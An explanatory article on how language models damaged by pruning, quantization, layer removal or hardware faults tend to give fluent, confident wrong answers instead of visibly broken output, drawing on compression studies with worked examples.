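# Do damaged AI models look broken? Fluent, confident errors after pruning, quantization, layer removal and hardware faults

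## What does it mean for a model to fail without looking broken?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After training, engineers delete or round many of these numbers so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and some delete whole layers. Faulty chips can also corrupt the numbers. Damage means any change to a trained network's weights, precision, layers or computations that wasn't meant to improve its answers. Compression counts as damage when it reduces the model's abilities. The intact model is the same model before the damage, and the dose is the amount of damage, such as the share of weights removed.

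Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and two copies of it are then damaged. One copy replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The other repeats "capital of of the capital of of the" until it reaches its length limit. These invented replies illustrate the two extremes of how damage can look. Any reader can see that the second reply is faulty, but noticing the error in the first requires knowing the capital or looking it up.

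Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied seven kinds of damage to eight open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that the errors were fluent answers in the requested form. However, when the models had to write a country's capital without a template, only 2 to 11% of the wrong answers named another capital from the test's list. That count excludes cities that aren't national capitals, such as Sydney, as well as misspellings and words that don't name a city.

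### From weights to words

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, adjusts the sum and passes it on, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains. Language models arrange these units in a stack of layers. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the smaller models in these experiments, has 32 layers.

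Text enters the stack as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the far end comes a raw score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with scores of 5 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. The formula gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If damage somewhere in the stack lowers Canberra's score to 3.5 and raises Sydney's to 4, Canberra drops to 36.6% and Sydney rises to 60.4%. Greedy decoding, the simplest way of generating text, always picks the most probable token, so the answer changes from Canberra to Sydney.

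The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole stack again to get the next one. Huang, Di and Li (2026) describe in *Not All Errors Are Equal* how a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the error can carry into the rest of the answer. A model that has written Sydney may well go on to describe the harbour in sentences that fit the mistake.

### Four ways to damage the calculation

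Pruning removes weights, in practice by setting them to zero, so a pruned connection adds nothing to the sum computed by the unit it feeds. Pruning can also switch off a whole unit, so that it passes nothing on. Sparsity is the share of weights removed. Some methods choose these weights at random, while others remove the ones estimated to matter least.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, by rounding it to the nearest of a small set of values. Four bits allow sixteen values, and two bits allow four. With sixteen values spaced 0.1 apart from −0.8 to 0.7, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2; with four values spaced 0.4 apart from −0.8 to 0.4, it becomes 0.4. A single rounding error hardly matters, but quantization makes billions of them at once, and the final scores move further if the errors add up than if they cancel out.

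Layer removal deletes whole layers and connects the layers on either side of the gap. The remaining weights don't change, but the layer after the gap now receives inputs unlike those it received in training.

Memory stores each number as a row of zeros and ones, called bits, and a hardware fault can flip one of them. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flip that turns 3.141 into 3248, while a flip elsewhere in the same number only slightly reduces its precision. A fault may hit a stored weight or an intermediate result. A corrupted weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. Even a momentary fault in an intermediate result can affect the whole answer, because the model keeps some of these results from the prompt in memory and reuses them for each new token.

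All four kinds of damage affect the output by shifting the scores that determine which token the model produces. The type of damage alone doesn't determine whether the result is a fluent wrong answer, such as "Sydney", or a string of fragments.

### Form, correctness and confidence

People who say that a model "looks broken" usually run together three separate properties of an answer. It can be well formed or malformed. It can be right or wrong. And the model can assign it a high or a low probability, which is what confidence means when nobody specifies otherwise. (A model can also write "I am certain", but that is more text, and damage can affect it like any other text.)

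A fluent error is a wrong answer that is grammatical, on topic and in the requested form, such as "Sydney" when the question is the capital of Australia. A visible breakdown is output that a reader can see is faulty without knowing the right answer, such as gibberish, looping or a broken template. "The capital of Australia is Tuesday" is grammatical, but it isn't a fluent error because any reader can see that a day of the week is not a city. A visible breakdown may still contain the right answer. If a model is told to write the capital twice with a comma between and writes "Canberra" once, it has clearly not followed the instruction, even though Canberra is correct.

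Damaged models often break the required format while still giving the correct answer. Wang and Bagci tested models with an intermediate amount of damage on the same questions in several answer formats. When the model had to write the answer twice, 83% of its errors broke the template, and 79% of those broken replies still contained the correct answer. About two thirds of all errors in that format were therefore correct answers in a broken template. When the model had to write only the answer, 0.2% of its errors broke the template. The same damage can thus be obvious or nearly invisible, depending on the format the user asks for.

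The 0.2% figure shows that damaged models kept to the requested format, but it does not by itself show that their wrong answers were sensible. The scoring looked at the first non-empty line, so a bare answer had almost no format to break, and a garbled word on that line could presumably pass.

A model's confidence can change separately from its accuracy. In the worked example, the intact model gave Canberra 86.7% and the damaged one gave Sydney 60.4%, a lower figure but one that would alarm few people. A user who reads only the text never sees it. In an analysis they label exploratory, Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy as damage increased. If that result holds up, damaged models are wrong more often and, on average, overconfident.

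### Machines that stop and machines that carry on

Reliability engineers worked on a version of this problem long before language models. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) described a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. A stopped machine does no further harm and is easy to recognize as failed. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) also requires that other processors can detect the halt, so that they can take over the work. Real hardware does not behave this way by default. Schlichting and Schneider treated fail-stop behaviour as something engineers have to build and can achieve only with high probability.

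In a silent failure, by contrast, the machine keeps running but produces wrong results. When hardware is the cause, engineers call this silent data corruption, meaning a wrong result with no error signal and no crash. Meta (2025), describing its own data centres, distinguishes this corruption, which leaves no trace, from devices that will not power on, which simple health checks find, and from intermittent crashes, which are harder to catch but do leave traces. Meta puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip. It gives no time span for either number, so they are mainly useful for comparing the two. Still, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 processors, and at one in a thousand, about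 sixteen of those would be affected.

Training supplies the clearest cases, although a fault during training is not damage in the sense used here, because the network is not yet finished. Some faults produce an invalid number. Every calculation that uses it gives another invalid number, so the fault spreads from chip to chip until the cluster halts, which is expensive but hard to miss. Other faults produce a wrong value within the normal range. The other machines then use it as if it were correct, and training appears to advance without improving the model, which Meta calls an "illusion of progress". This can go unnoticed for weeks or months. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained identical models on healthy machines and on machines that had failed tests for silent corruption. The usual measure of training error stayed close on both while the weights drifted apart. On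 some of the faulty machines, however, the error jumped suddenly during later training.

A trained language model has no built-in way to stop when its calculations go wrong. As long as the scores it computes for possible next tokens are ordinary numbers, the final formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%, and one token ranks highest. Even badly corrupted scores therefore produce a next word, so the model fails silently unless someone adds an outside check.

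Hardware terms such as "silent data corruption" can mislead here, because they describe what the hardware reports, while a fluent error is one that a reader can't detect from the text alone. A flipped bit may raise no error signal and still fill the user's screen with nonsense. With pruning, the engineer removes weights on purpose and knows exactly how many are gone, but a person who reads the wrong answer "Sydney" sees no sign of the damage.

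### Graceful degradation

In the 1980s, neural network researchers called a network's ability to keep working when damaged "graceful degradation", and counted it among the main attractions of the approach. After noise or the loss of some units, a network's response is "still appropriate, though somewhat less accurate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas conventional computers typically fail outright.

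The usual explanation is that the network has no single place where it keeps a given fact. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton (1986), in *The Appeal of PDP*, put the knowledge in the strengths of the connections, and in the models that interested them most, each item was spread over a great many connections that it shared with other items. Losing a few of them blurs many memories slightly and erases none. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for such networks.)

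Their best-known illustration is a small network that stores the members of two invented street gangs, along with each member's age, schooling, marital status and occupation. Given a description with an error in it, the network still tends to settle on the person who fits best. They called this graceful degradation and "a natural by-product" of how retrieval works. In this example the description is faulty and the network is intact, so it is related to weight damage but isn't an instance of it.

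A nearby example is closer to a failure that doesn't look broken. The researchers removed the information that a gang member named Lance was a burglar, then asked the network about him. This partly activated the entries for members who resembled Lance in other ways. These members all had the same occupation, so the network gave that as Lance's instead of leaving a blank. The researchers presented this as useful, since similar people often have similar traits, but conceded that nothing guarantees the filled-in answer is right.

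A network's ability to fill gaps also starts to make damage harder to notice. It fills a gap with something typical of its kind, so it gives a burglar an occupation, or a country a city. A wrong answer that is "still appropriate" is very close to the definition of a fluent error, because its fit with the question makes it hard to catch. A conventional program with a corrupted instruction will often crash, so its owner knows to fix it. The network keeps answering, and because most of its answers are still good, the wrong ones are easier to believe.

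Graceful degradation can still be useful. When someone checks the output anyway, a model that is right nine times in ten is better than one that has halted. It is a problem for users whose only check is whether the answer reads well. The old idea also doesn't imply that degradation stays graceful at every level of damage. Those networks had at most hundreds of units and did not write prose, so only experiments can show whether a model with billions of weights declines in the same way.

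### What there is to measure

The experiment has to determine what share of new errors a reader could spot without knowing the correct answer, at a given dose of damage. A new error is a wrong answer from the damaged model to a question that the intact model answers correctly.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the intact model gets 800 right. After pruning, the model gets 200 of those 800 wrong, and 30 of those 200 replies are garbled. The visible share of the new errors is 30 out of 200, or 15%. A careful reader who rejects every garbled reply still accepts the other 170 errors. Dividing by all 1,000 questions instead would give 3%, which measures how often the reader will see garbled text, not how much of the damage it reveals.

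The answer format has to stay fixed when measuring the visible share of errors, given the gap between 0.2% and 83%. Whether a right answer in a broken template counts as an error also matters, because counting such answers raises the visible share even though they show no loss of knowledge.

Doses are also hard to compare, because there is no direct way to tell whether removing half the weights does more damage than removing four layers. Even within pruning, the same percentage of missing weights can do different amounts of damage. Wang and Bagci covered much the same range of lost ability by zeroing up to 24% of the weights at random and up to 75% with a method that spares the important ones. They therefore set the random doses by effect, raising each until the model's score on a set of short questions had fallen to fixed levels between 95% and 8% of its original value. Comparing visible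 shares at equal loss of ability, rather than at equal numbers of missing weights, is probably the fairest way to test whether one kind of damage is harder to notice than another.

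## What goes wrong when individual weights are removed or rounded?

Engineers who compress a language model usually look for the weights whose loss will change the model's calculations least. The experiments on damaged models repeatedly use Wanda and SparseGPT, which remove weights, and GPTQ, which rounds them. All three work on a finished model without further training. SparseGPT and GPTQ can each compress a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single graphics processor.

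### How Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ work

The traditional pruning rule, which removes the weights closest to zero, works well on small networks but badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, tried it on a model with 175 billion parameters. The model kept its accuracy only up to the removal of 10% of its weights and collapsed beyond 30%. Their own method removed 60% with minor losses.

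The old rule fails because it ignores what the weights multiply. In large language models a few of the signals passing between layers are about 100 times stronger than the rest, so a small weight on a strong signal can matter more than a large weight on a weak one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed Wanda around this fact. Wanda runs a sample text through the model, usually 128 passages from web pages, and records how strong each input signal is. Each weight then gets a score:

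$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here W is the weight that connects input j to unit i, and the second factor is the overall size of input j across the sample text. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 and a weight of 0.8 on an input of size 2. The scores are 5 and 1.6, so Wanda removes the 0.8, whereas the old rule would remove the 0.1.

Wanda ranks the weights separately for each unit, so at 50% sparsity every unit loses half of its incoming connections. It prunes each layer before scoring the next, because pruning slightly changes the next layer's inputs. The remaining weights keep their old values. Removing half the weights with Wanda lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's average accuracy on seven tasks from 59.7% to 56.2%, while the older rule of removing the smallest weights lowered it to 51.1%. The 70-billion-parameter version lost almost no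 accuracy with Wanda.

SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that remain. Suppose two inputs to a unit always carry the same signal, with weights of 0.3 and 0.5. If SparseGPT deletes the first weight and raises the second to 0.8, the unit's output doesn't change at all. Real inputs overlap only in part, so the repair is only partial. SparseGPT measures the overlaps on the sample text, collects them in a table H, and estimates the error that would remain after removing weight m and adjusting the others as well as possible:

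$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

This error is small if the weight is small, if its input is weak, or if other inputs can substitute for that input. SparseGPT works through a layer's weights in blocks of 128 columns, zeroing the weights with the smallest errors in each block and adjusting later weights to compensate. Sun and colleagues showed that the error formula reduces to the square of their Wanda score if the overlaps between different inputs are ignored.

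GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to rounding. The method rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for each error. For example, two inputs might again be identical, with weights of 0.23 and 0.44 and permitted values 0.1 apart. Rounding each weight separately gives 0.2 and 0.4, which add up to 0.6 instead of 0.67. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.2 and adds the missing 0.03 to the second, which becomes 0.47 and rounds to 0.5. The total is now 0.7, so the error falls from 0.07 to 0.03.

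All three methods are designed to keep each layer's output on the sample text close to the original, without testing whether the model still answers questions correctly. Since 128 passages can cover only a tiny share of what a model has learned, removing a weight that matters mainly for an obscure fact might seem to have little effect.

### Losses that an average hides

Compressing a model can do concentrated harm in some categories while barely changing its average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and removed some of the weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to tell real effects from chance. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 categories the change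 differed significantly from the average change. With 90% of the weights removed, average accuracy was still 72.6%, but the number of such categories rose to 637. Rounding the weights to 8 bits affected fewer categories, between 119 and 144.

They then singled out the images on which most pruned networks gave a different label from most intact ones. At 90% sparsity, these made up about a tenth of the test images. Even intact networks labeled only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% overall. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44% of these images, but only 9% of others, required a choice between very similar categories, such as rock crab and fiddler crab. A fifth of these images also had a wrong or inadequate official label, so some of the apparent forgetting was a changed guess about an image with no reliable correct answer.

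An image classifier can't produce gibberish, because it can only output a category from a fixed list. A pruned classifier that calls a rock crab a fiddler crab is making the same kind of mistake as a language model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, found the same pattern in text. They used two older, much smaller language models, BERT and BiLSTM, to sort texts into categories, and pruned them in eight ways. With half the weights removed, BERT's majority prediction changed on 9 to 13% of film reviews, depending on the method. The texts whose predictions changed tended to be longer and contain harder words, and they came from nearly all categories, common or rare. Some changes were still startling. Given a sentence about a woman painting a mural, the intact model correctly classified the claim that a woman was painting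 as true, but the pruned model classified it as contradicting the sentence.

Accuracy fell much further on these texts than it did on average. Part of that gap comes from how the texts were selected, since texts on which both models give the same answer can't show much difference in accuracy. The finding still shows that an average can hide larger losses on some texts, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge a modern chat model loses.

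### How many known facts disappear

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, made that measurement on three chat models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using 11 compression methods. Their main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 short factual questions built from the Wikidata database. They counted knowledge as lost when a model answered a question correctly before compression but not after.

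The losses for Llama-3.1-8B appear below next to its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text's tokens, on average (lower is better).

| Compression of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Share of known PopQA answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | – |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 8.4 | 22.3% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 10.0 | 53.0% |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 1,613 | 97.3% |
| Wanda, 30% sparsity | 9.3 | 22.6% |
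| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 12.7 | 54.7% |
| Wanda, 70% sparsity | 237 | 98.7% |

Removing 5% of the layers, another mild setting, made the model lose 35.0% of its known answers. Wu and colleagues therefore report a loss of 22 to 35% in conditions where, they say, standard measures suggest minimal harm.

The paper defines these percentages inconsistently. Its formula divides the lost answers by all the questions in a group, but in the text they are percentages of previously correct answers. The intact Llama answered only 26% of the PopQA questions correctly, so it couldn't lose more than 26% of all questions. The reported losses go up to 99%, so the text's definition must be the right one. Out of 1,000 questions, the intact model therefore gets about 260 right, and 4-bit GPTQ turns about 58 of those into errors.

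The claim that standard measures hardly move is somewhat overstated. Perplexity rose by 19% under 4-bit GPTQ and by 30% under the mildest Wanda setting, and an engineer comparing either compressed model with the original would notice. The 3-bit model is better evidence that perplexity can mislead. Its perplexity of 10.0 looks unremarkable (the intact Gemma-2-9B scores 10.2 on the same text), but it has lost more than half of the known answers.

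Methods that use the same number of bits also differ in how much harm they do. At each method's mildest setting, the three models lost between 7.5% and 56.5% of known answers. The highest loss was in Llama, rounded to 4 bits with a method called AQLM. Some of the lost answers may have been close calls that almost any small change would flip, so these rates probably overstate how much knowledge the weights lost. The scoring also counts any reply without an accepted answer as wrong, whether it is a false name or a string of fragments, so the rates don't show how many of the new errors a reader could spot.

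### The order in which abilities fail

Earlier studies disagreed about which abilities compression damages first. Some found that pruning hurt factual recall before other skills, and others found that reasoning declined while knowledge survived. Wang and Bagci argue that many of these studies compared unlike tests. A model that guesses gets 25% on a four-option test and almost nothing on a test that requires a written answer, so the same damage can look worse on the written test. They recalculated 13 published rankings of fragile tasks, either correcting for guessing or comparing only tasks with the same answer format. In nine of the 13, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed.

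In their own experiment, they gave the same tests to models with different kinds of damage. Four of the seven kinds were random: adding noise to every weight, zeroing weights, switching off units and deleting layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested the eight models on 16 tasks of 300 questions each, including adding two-digit numbers, naming capitals, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions. Each task came in four formats, in which the model had to choose among candidates, write only the answer, put it in JSON, a structured text format, or write it twice.

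In total they evaluated more than 1,100 damaged conditions. They preregistered their main tests, fixing the predictions, pass marks and analysis in advance. Several later tests reused existing outputs, so those are somewhat weaker evidence.

To compare tasks fairly, Wang and Bagci first subtracted what guessing would earn. If a model scores 85% intact and 55% damaged on a four-option test, it started 60 points above chance and is now 30 points above, so it keeps half of its ability. They then fitted the ability c that a task keeps with a simple curve:

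$$c \approx e^{-n h}$$

The strength of the damage, h, is the same for every task, and n is the task's fragility. At h = 0.7, a task with n = 1 keeps about half of its score and a task with n = 2 keeps about a quarter. If two kinds of damage give the tasks the same ranking by fragility, they destroy abilities in the same order at any strength.

The fragility rankings of tasks agreed closely across types of damage. Within the same model, the median correlation between task fragilities was 0.90 for two kinds of random damage and 0.875 for compression against random damage, where 1 is perfect agreement. A few extreme tasks can inflate such figures, but the correlation between compression and random damage was still 0.73 without the three sturdiest tasks and the most fragile one. For comparison, shuffling the task labels gave correlations below 0.19 in 95% of cases.

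In every model, naming the capitals of well-known countries was among the last abilities to fail. Models failed at exam-style knowledge questions earlier than at the average task, so factual knowledge doesn't disappear all at once. Sums became more fragile with each additional number. The answer format mattered about as much as the task. Models could still choose the right answer from a list after they had begun to fail at writing it, and they failed even earlier when they had to follow a fixed template.

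The choice of sample text therefore looks less important than the design of the methods suggests. Wanda mostly destroys the same abilities as random zeroing, which we wouldn't expect if the 128 passages determined what a model loses. Careful selection lets an engineer remove far more weights before the damage becomes noticeable, but it seems to have little effect on which short-answer skills decline first.

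The shared order also makes it possible to predict how compression will affect accuracy. Wang and Bagci measured each task's fragility under random damage, estimated the overall strength of the compression from four tasks, and predicted accuracy on the other twelve. Their predictions were typically off by 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when they assumed that every ability declined equally. Predictions based on fragilities measured in other model families were almost as accurate.

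Four preregistered tests failed, which limits these conclusions. In one, the forecast missed by more than the 10 points allowed, although two runs of the same random damage already differ by about 12. Another dropped the correction for guessing from written answers. Choosing an answer then withstood damage better than writing one in only five of the eight models, short of the seven required.

The third failure was with GPTQ. Its order of loss matched random damage reasonably well within each model, but the median correlation between models was only 0.095, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. Measurement noise may explain part of this low correlation, because it was calculated from six pairs of models with only three or four GPTQ settings per model, half as many settings as for Wanda. Borrowed fragilities still predicted accuracy under GPTQ about as well as under Wanda. These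 results are not enough to show whether rounding damages every model in its own way.

The shared order of fragility failed its test on long answers, the most important failure for everyday use because people often ask chatbots for them. Four models were tested on solving maths problems step by step, writing code, following detailed instructions and issuing commands to software, after damage from either random noise or Wanda pruning. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place in the order, short of the 12 needed to pass. Step-by-step maths was more fragile under Wanda than under noise in three of the four models. The shared order is therefore a finding about short answers.

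### Do rare facts go first, or common ones?

Wang and Bagci also examined which facts are lost first within a single task. They counted how often each answer occurs in Dolma, a public collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens, and compared the count with how often damaged models still got the question right, using only questions that the intact model had answered correctly. Rarer answers tended to fail first. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions, and it was positive under each of the seven kinds of damage. It was 0.08 in a control task where the model only had to look up a code in the prompt. The correlations for capitals and science questions are moderate, so frequency only partly explains which facts survive.

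Wu and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They divided the PopQA questions into a popular, a middle and an obscure third, based on views of the subject's Wikipedia page. In 93 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, the model lost a larger share of its known answers in the popular third than in the obscure third. Llama with 5% of its layers removed lost 19% of its known answers in the obscure third and 38 to 40% in the other two thirds. Accuracy was still highest on popular subjects after most compression, because it had started much higher there.

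The two results can both hold, because a famous subject may have a rare answer and an obscure subject a common one. A question about a little-known local politician's occupation has an obscure subject, but its answer, "politician", is a very common word. A question about a film star's father has a famous subject, but its answer is probably an unfamiliar name. Wang and Bagci separated the effects of subject and answer frequency for capitals. Among countries mentioned equally often, those whose capitals were mentioned more often survived better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. Among capitals mentioned equally often, the frequency of the country made little difference (−0.22 to 0.18).

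Their other objection is that Wu and colleagues compared each group's accuracy before and after compression without restricting the comparison to facts the intact model knew. That applies to the paper's retention figures, but it doesn't explain the loss rates, which count only previously correct answers and still show popular subjects losing more. To explain those, one has to assume that many correct answers about obscure subjects were lucky guesses. A model that answers "politician" for every unknown person will sometimes be right, and it will still be right in those cases if damage pushes it further towards common answers.

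That is plausible, and evidence from a second test fits it. On Head-to-Tail, which has about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic work and general topics, popular subjects lost more in only 48 of the 105 combinations, about what chance would give. If the popularity of the subject drove the losses, it should probably have mattered there too. But Wang and Bagci did not reanalyse the PopQA data, and they separated the two influences using 78 countries, all much better known than the obscure people in PopQA. Sorting the lost PopQA answers by the frequency of the answer would be a direct test. For now, the frequency of the answer looks like the better guide to what a compressed model forgets, but this has not been established.

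### Wrong answers that sound familiar

If damage favours common answers, a damaged model's wrong answers should also tend to be common ones. Wang and Bagci tested this in analyses they label exploratory. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, that city appeared more often in the training text than the correct one in 62 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This may matter more to readers of the output than which answers are lost first, because a familiar wrong answer attracts less suspicion than an odd one.

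The figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers only the small share of wrong bare answers that named another capital on the list. The rate expected by chance is also above 50%, because the model gets rare capitals wrong first, and a capital picked at random from the list would usually be more common than the one it replaced.

The multiple-choice errors are better evidence, because each one was a choice among three wrong options, and random picking would land on the most frequent of them a third of the time. Damaged models picked it in 48 to 62% of their errors. On yes-or-no questions, their answers also shifted towards whichever of the two was more common. These results suggest that damaged models do favour more common answers when choosing from a list. It is much less clear how strongly they favour them when writing freely.

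### When the facts are in the prompt

*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Pruned models invented less than the originals when they summarized documents, and the risk fell as more weights were removed. The researchers had expected that pruning might make models invent more. They used SparseGPT and Wanda to remove half the weights of five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested them on news articles, legal terms and medical abstracts. They stopped at 50% because models lose their command of language soon after that.

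They attribute this to pruned models relying more heavily on the source document and reusing more of its wording. This is compatible with the loss of facts in question answering, because a PopQA question requires the model to recall the answer from its weights, whereas a summary can take every fact from the source. A model with weaker recall has less material of its own to add, so staying close to the source may be its easiest option.

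The automatic scores also tend to be higher for summaries that copy from the document. One of them checks whether each sentence of the summary follows from a sentence in the document, so a summary made of copied sentences passes easily even if it leaves out the main point. Word overlap with each dataset's reference summaries gives a rough idea of how much quality was lost, which varied by model. On one set of news articles, pruning with SparseGPT lowered the overlap score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 38.9 to 34.0, but that of the 70-billion-parameter version only from 39.3 to 38.2.

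## What goes wrong when whole layers or other large parts are removed?

Wanda and SparseGPT remove some of the connections inside a network but keep all of its layers. Engineers can also delete whole layers, or large groups of units from every layer. This reduces the computation on ordinary hardware, whereas setting scattered connections to zero saves time only with special support. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed about a quarter of the layers from a Llama and a Qwen model, which then generated text about 1.3 times as fast.

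### How a network runs with layers missing

Each layer adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write this as

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + f(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)})$$

Here x is the list of numbers that enters layer ℓ, θ is the set of weights in that layer, and f is the correction the layer computes. Because the list has the same length at every layer, layer 26 can take the output of layer 20 directly when layers 21 to 25 are removed, and the program runs without an error. If the five missing corrections were small, layer 26 receives nearly its usual input.

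To find such layers, Gromov and colleagues run sample text through the model and measure the angle between the list entering a block of n layers and the list leaving it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If (3, 4) enters a block and (4, 3) leaves it, the fraction is 0.96, the angle is about 16 degrees and d is 0.09. If (4, −3) leaves it instead, the angle is 90 degrees and d is 0.5. The researchers delete the block with the smallest average distance. This block is usually in the deeper part of the network, but the last layer changes its input a lot and has to stay. A similar score, Block Influence, rates each layer separately as 1 minus the average fraction.

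A low score means that a layer changes little on typical text. That little could still decide a close contest between Canberra and Sydney.

### Knowledge scores that hold and then collapse

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed almost flat and then fell sharply to what guessing would score. The drop came at about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45 to 55% in the Llama 2 models. The researchers took this as evidence that the deeper layers aren't essential for storing knowledge.

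Maths scores, however, fell as soon as any layers were removed from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that a model solves in writing. There are at least two possible explanations: the deeper layers might do the reasoning, or a damaged model might go wrong in any long answer. To test this, the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat, which favours the idea that the deeper layers do the reasoning. But the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so its score had much less room to fall.

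The claim about knowledge is also hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that removing 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's layers made it fail 35% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. But they used a different model, and PopQA requires a written answer, while MMLU is multiple choice.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

A model that writes gibberish can still get full marks on many multiple-choice tests, because these tests don't require it to write anything. The scoring program gives the model the question and counts whichever option the model rates most probable as its answer. Suppose a damaged model gives 90% to the word "step", 4% to B, 2% to A, and 1% each to C and D. If B is correct, the program marks the model correct, although a user who asked the same question would see "step".

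Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. Scoring by option likelihood suggested that only the earliest layers mattered much, but when the models had to generate their answers, removing middle or deeper layers also caused substantial losses.

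In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) removed four of the 36 layers from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Its GSM8K score fell from 88% to 49%, and its score on a set of programming problems fell from 75% to under 3%. When the damaged model had 64 attempts at each GSM8K problem, at least one was right for 91% of the problems. The model could still produce many correct solutions, but this doesn't amount to a recovery, because a user gets one answer and can't tell which of the 64 to trust.

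The same thing happens when engineers remove individual weights. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, took questions that an intact Qwen model with 8 billion parameters could answer both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list, then removed half the model's weights with Wanda. On 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer wrote it. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". The researchers count the second answer as incorrect, though it is only less precise, so some of the measured loss may be a loss of detail.

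A model can score well on written answers even when its output visibly breaks down, if the scoring program finds the right answer and ignores the text after it.

### Readable text with wrong sums

Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral) and tested them on GSM8K math problems, programming problems and news summaries. Without its layer 24, Mistral gave a valid response and then kept rambling. Repetition rose steeply, but the model's scores did not fall, so they didn't show the breakdown.

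The researchers measured repetition by counting how often four-token sequences recurred and by using Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs resemble one another. In some cases, such as when they removed layer 2 from Qwen, the model both repeated itself and lost ability. But near the sharpest drops in maths and programming ability in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely intact. Summaries held up much better than maths or code, except when removing a layer made the text break down generally.

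In one of their examples, a man has 32 chickens that each lay 6 eggs a day, and the question is how many eggs he collects in a week. The pruned model sets out the right steps in the right order but gets both multiplications wrong. It gives 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, then 364 × 7 as 2,448 instead of 2,548. The correct answer is 1,344. A reader who followed the steps without checking the arithmetic would not notice anything wrong.

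To test whether the models were failing at arithmetic or going wrong while writing out a long answer, Shrestha and colleagues gave them 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single digit, and checked only the first token. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still substantially reduced accuracy. Since the model did not have to write a long answer, the damage must have affected the calculation itself. The layers that mattered on this test also tended to matter on GSM8K, which suggests that arithmetic errors explain many of the failed word problems, although the researchers did not trace each failure to its cause.

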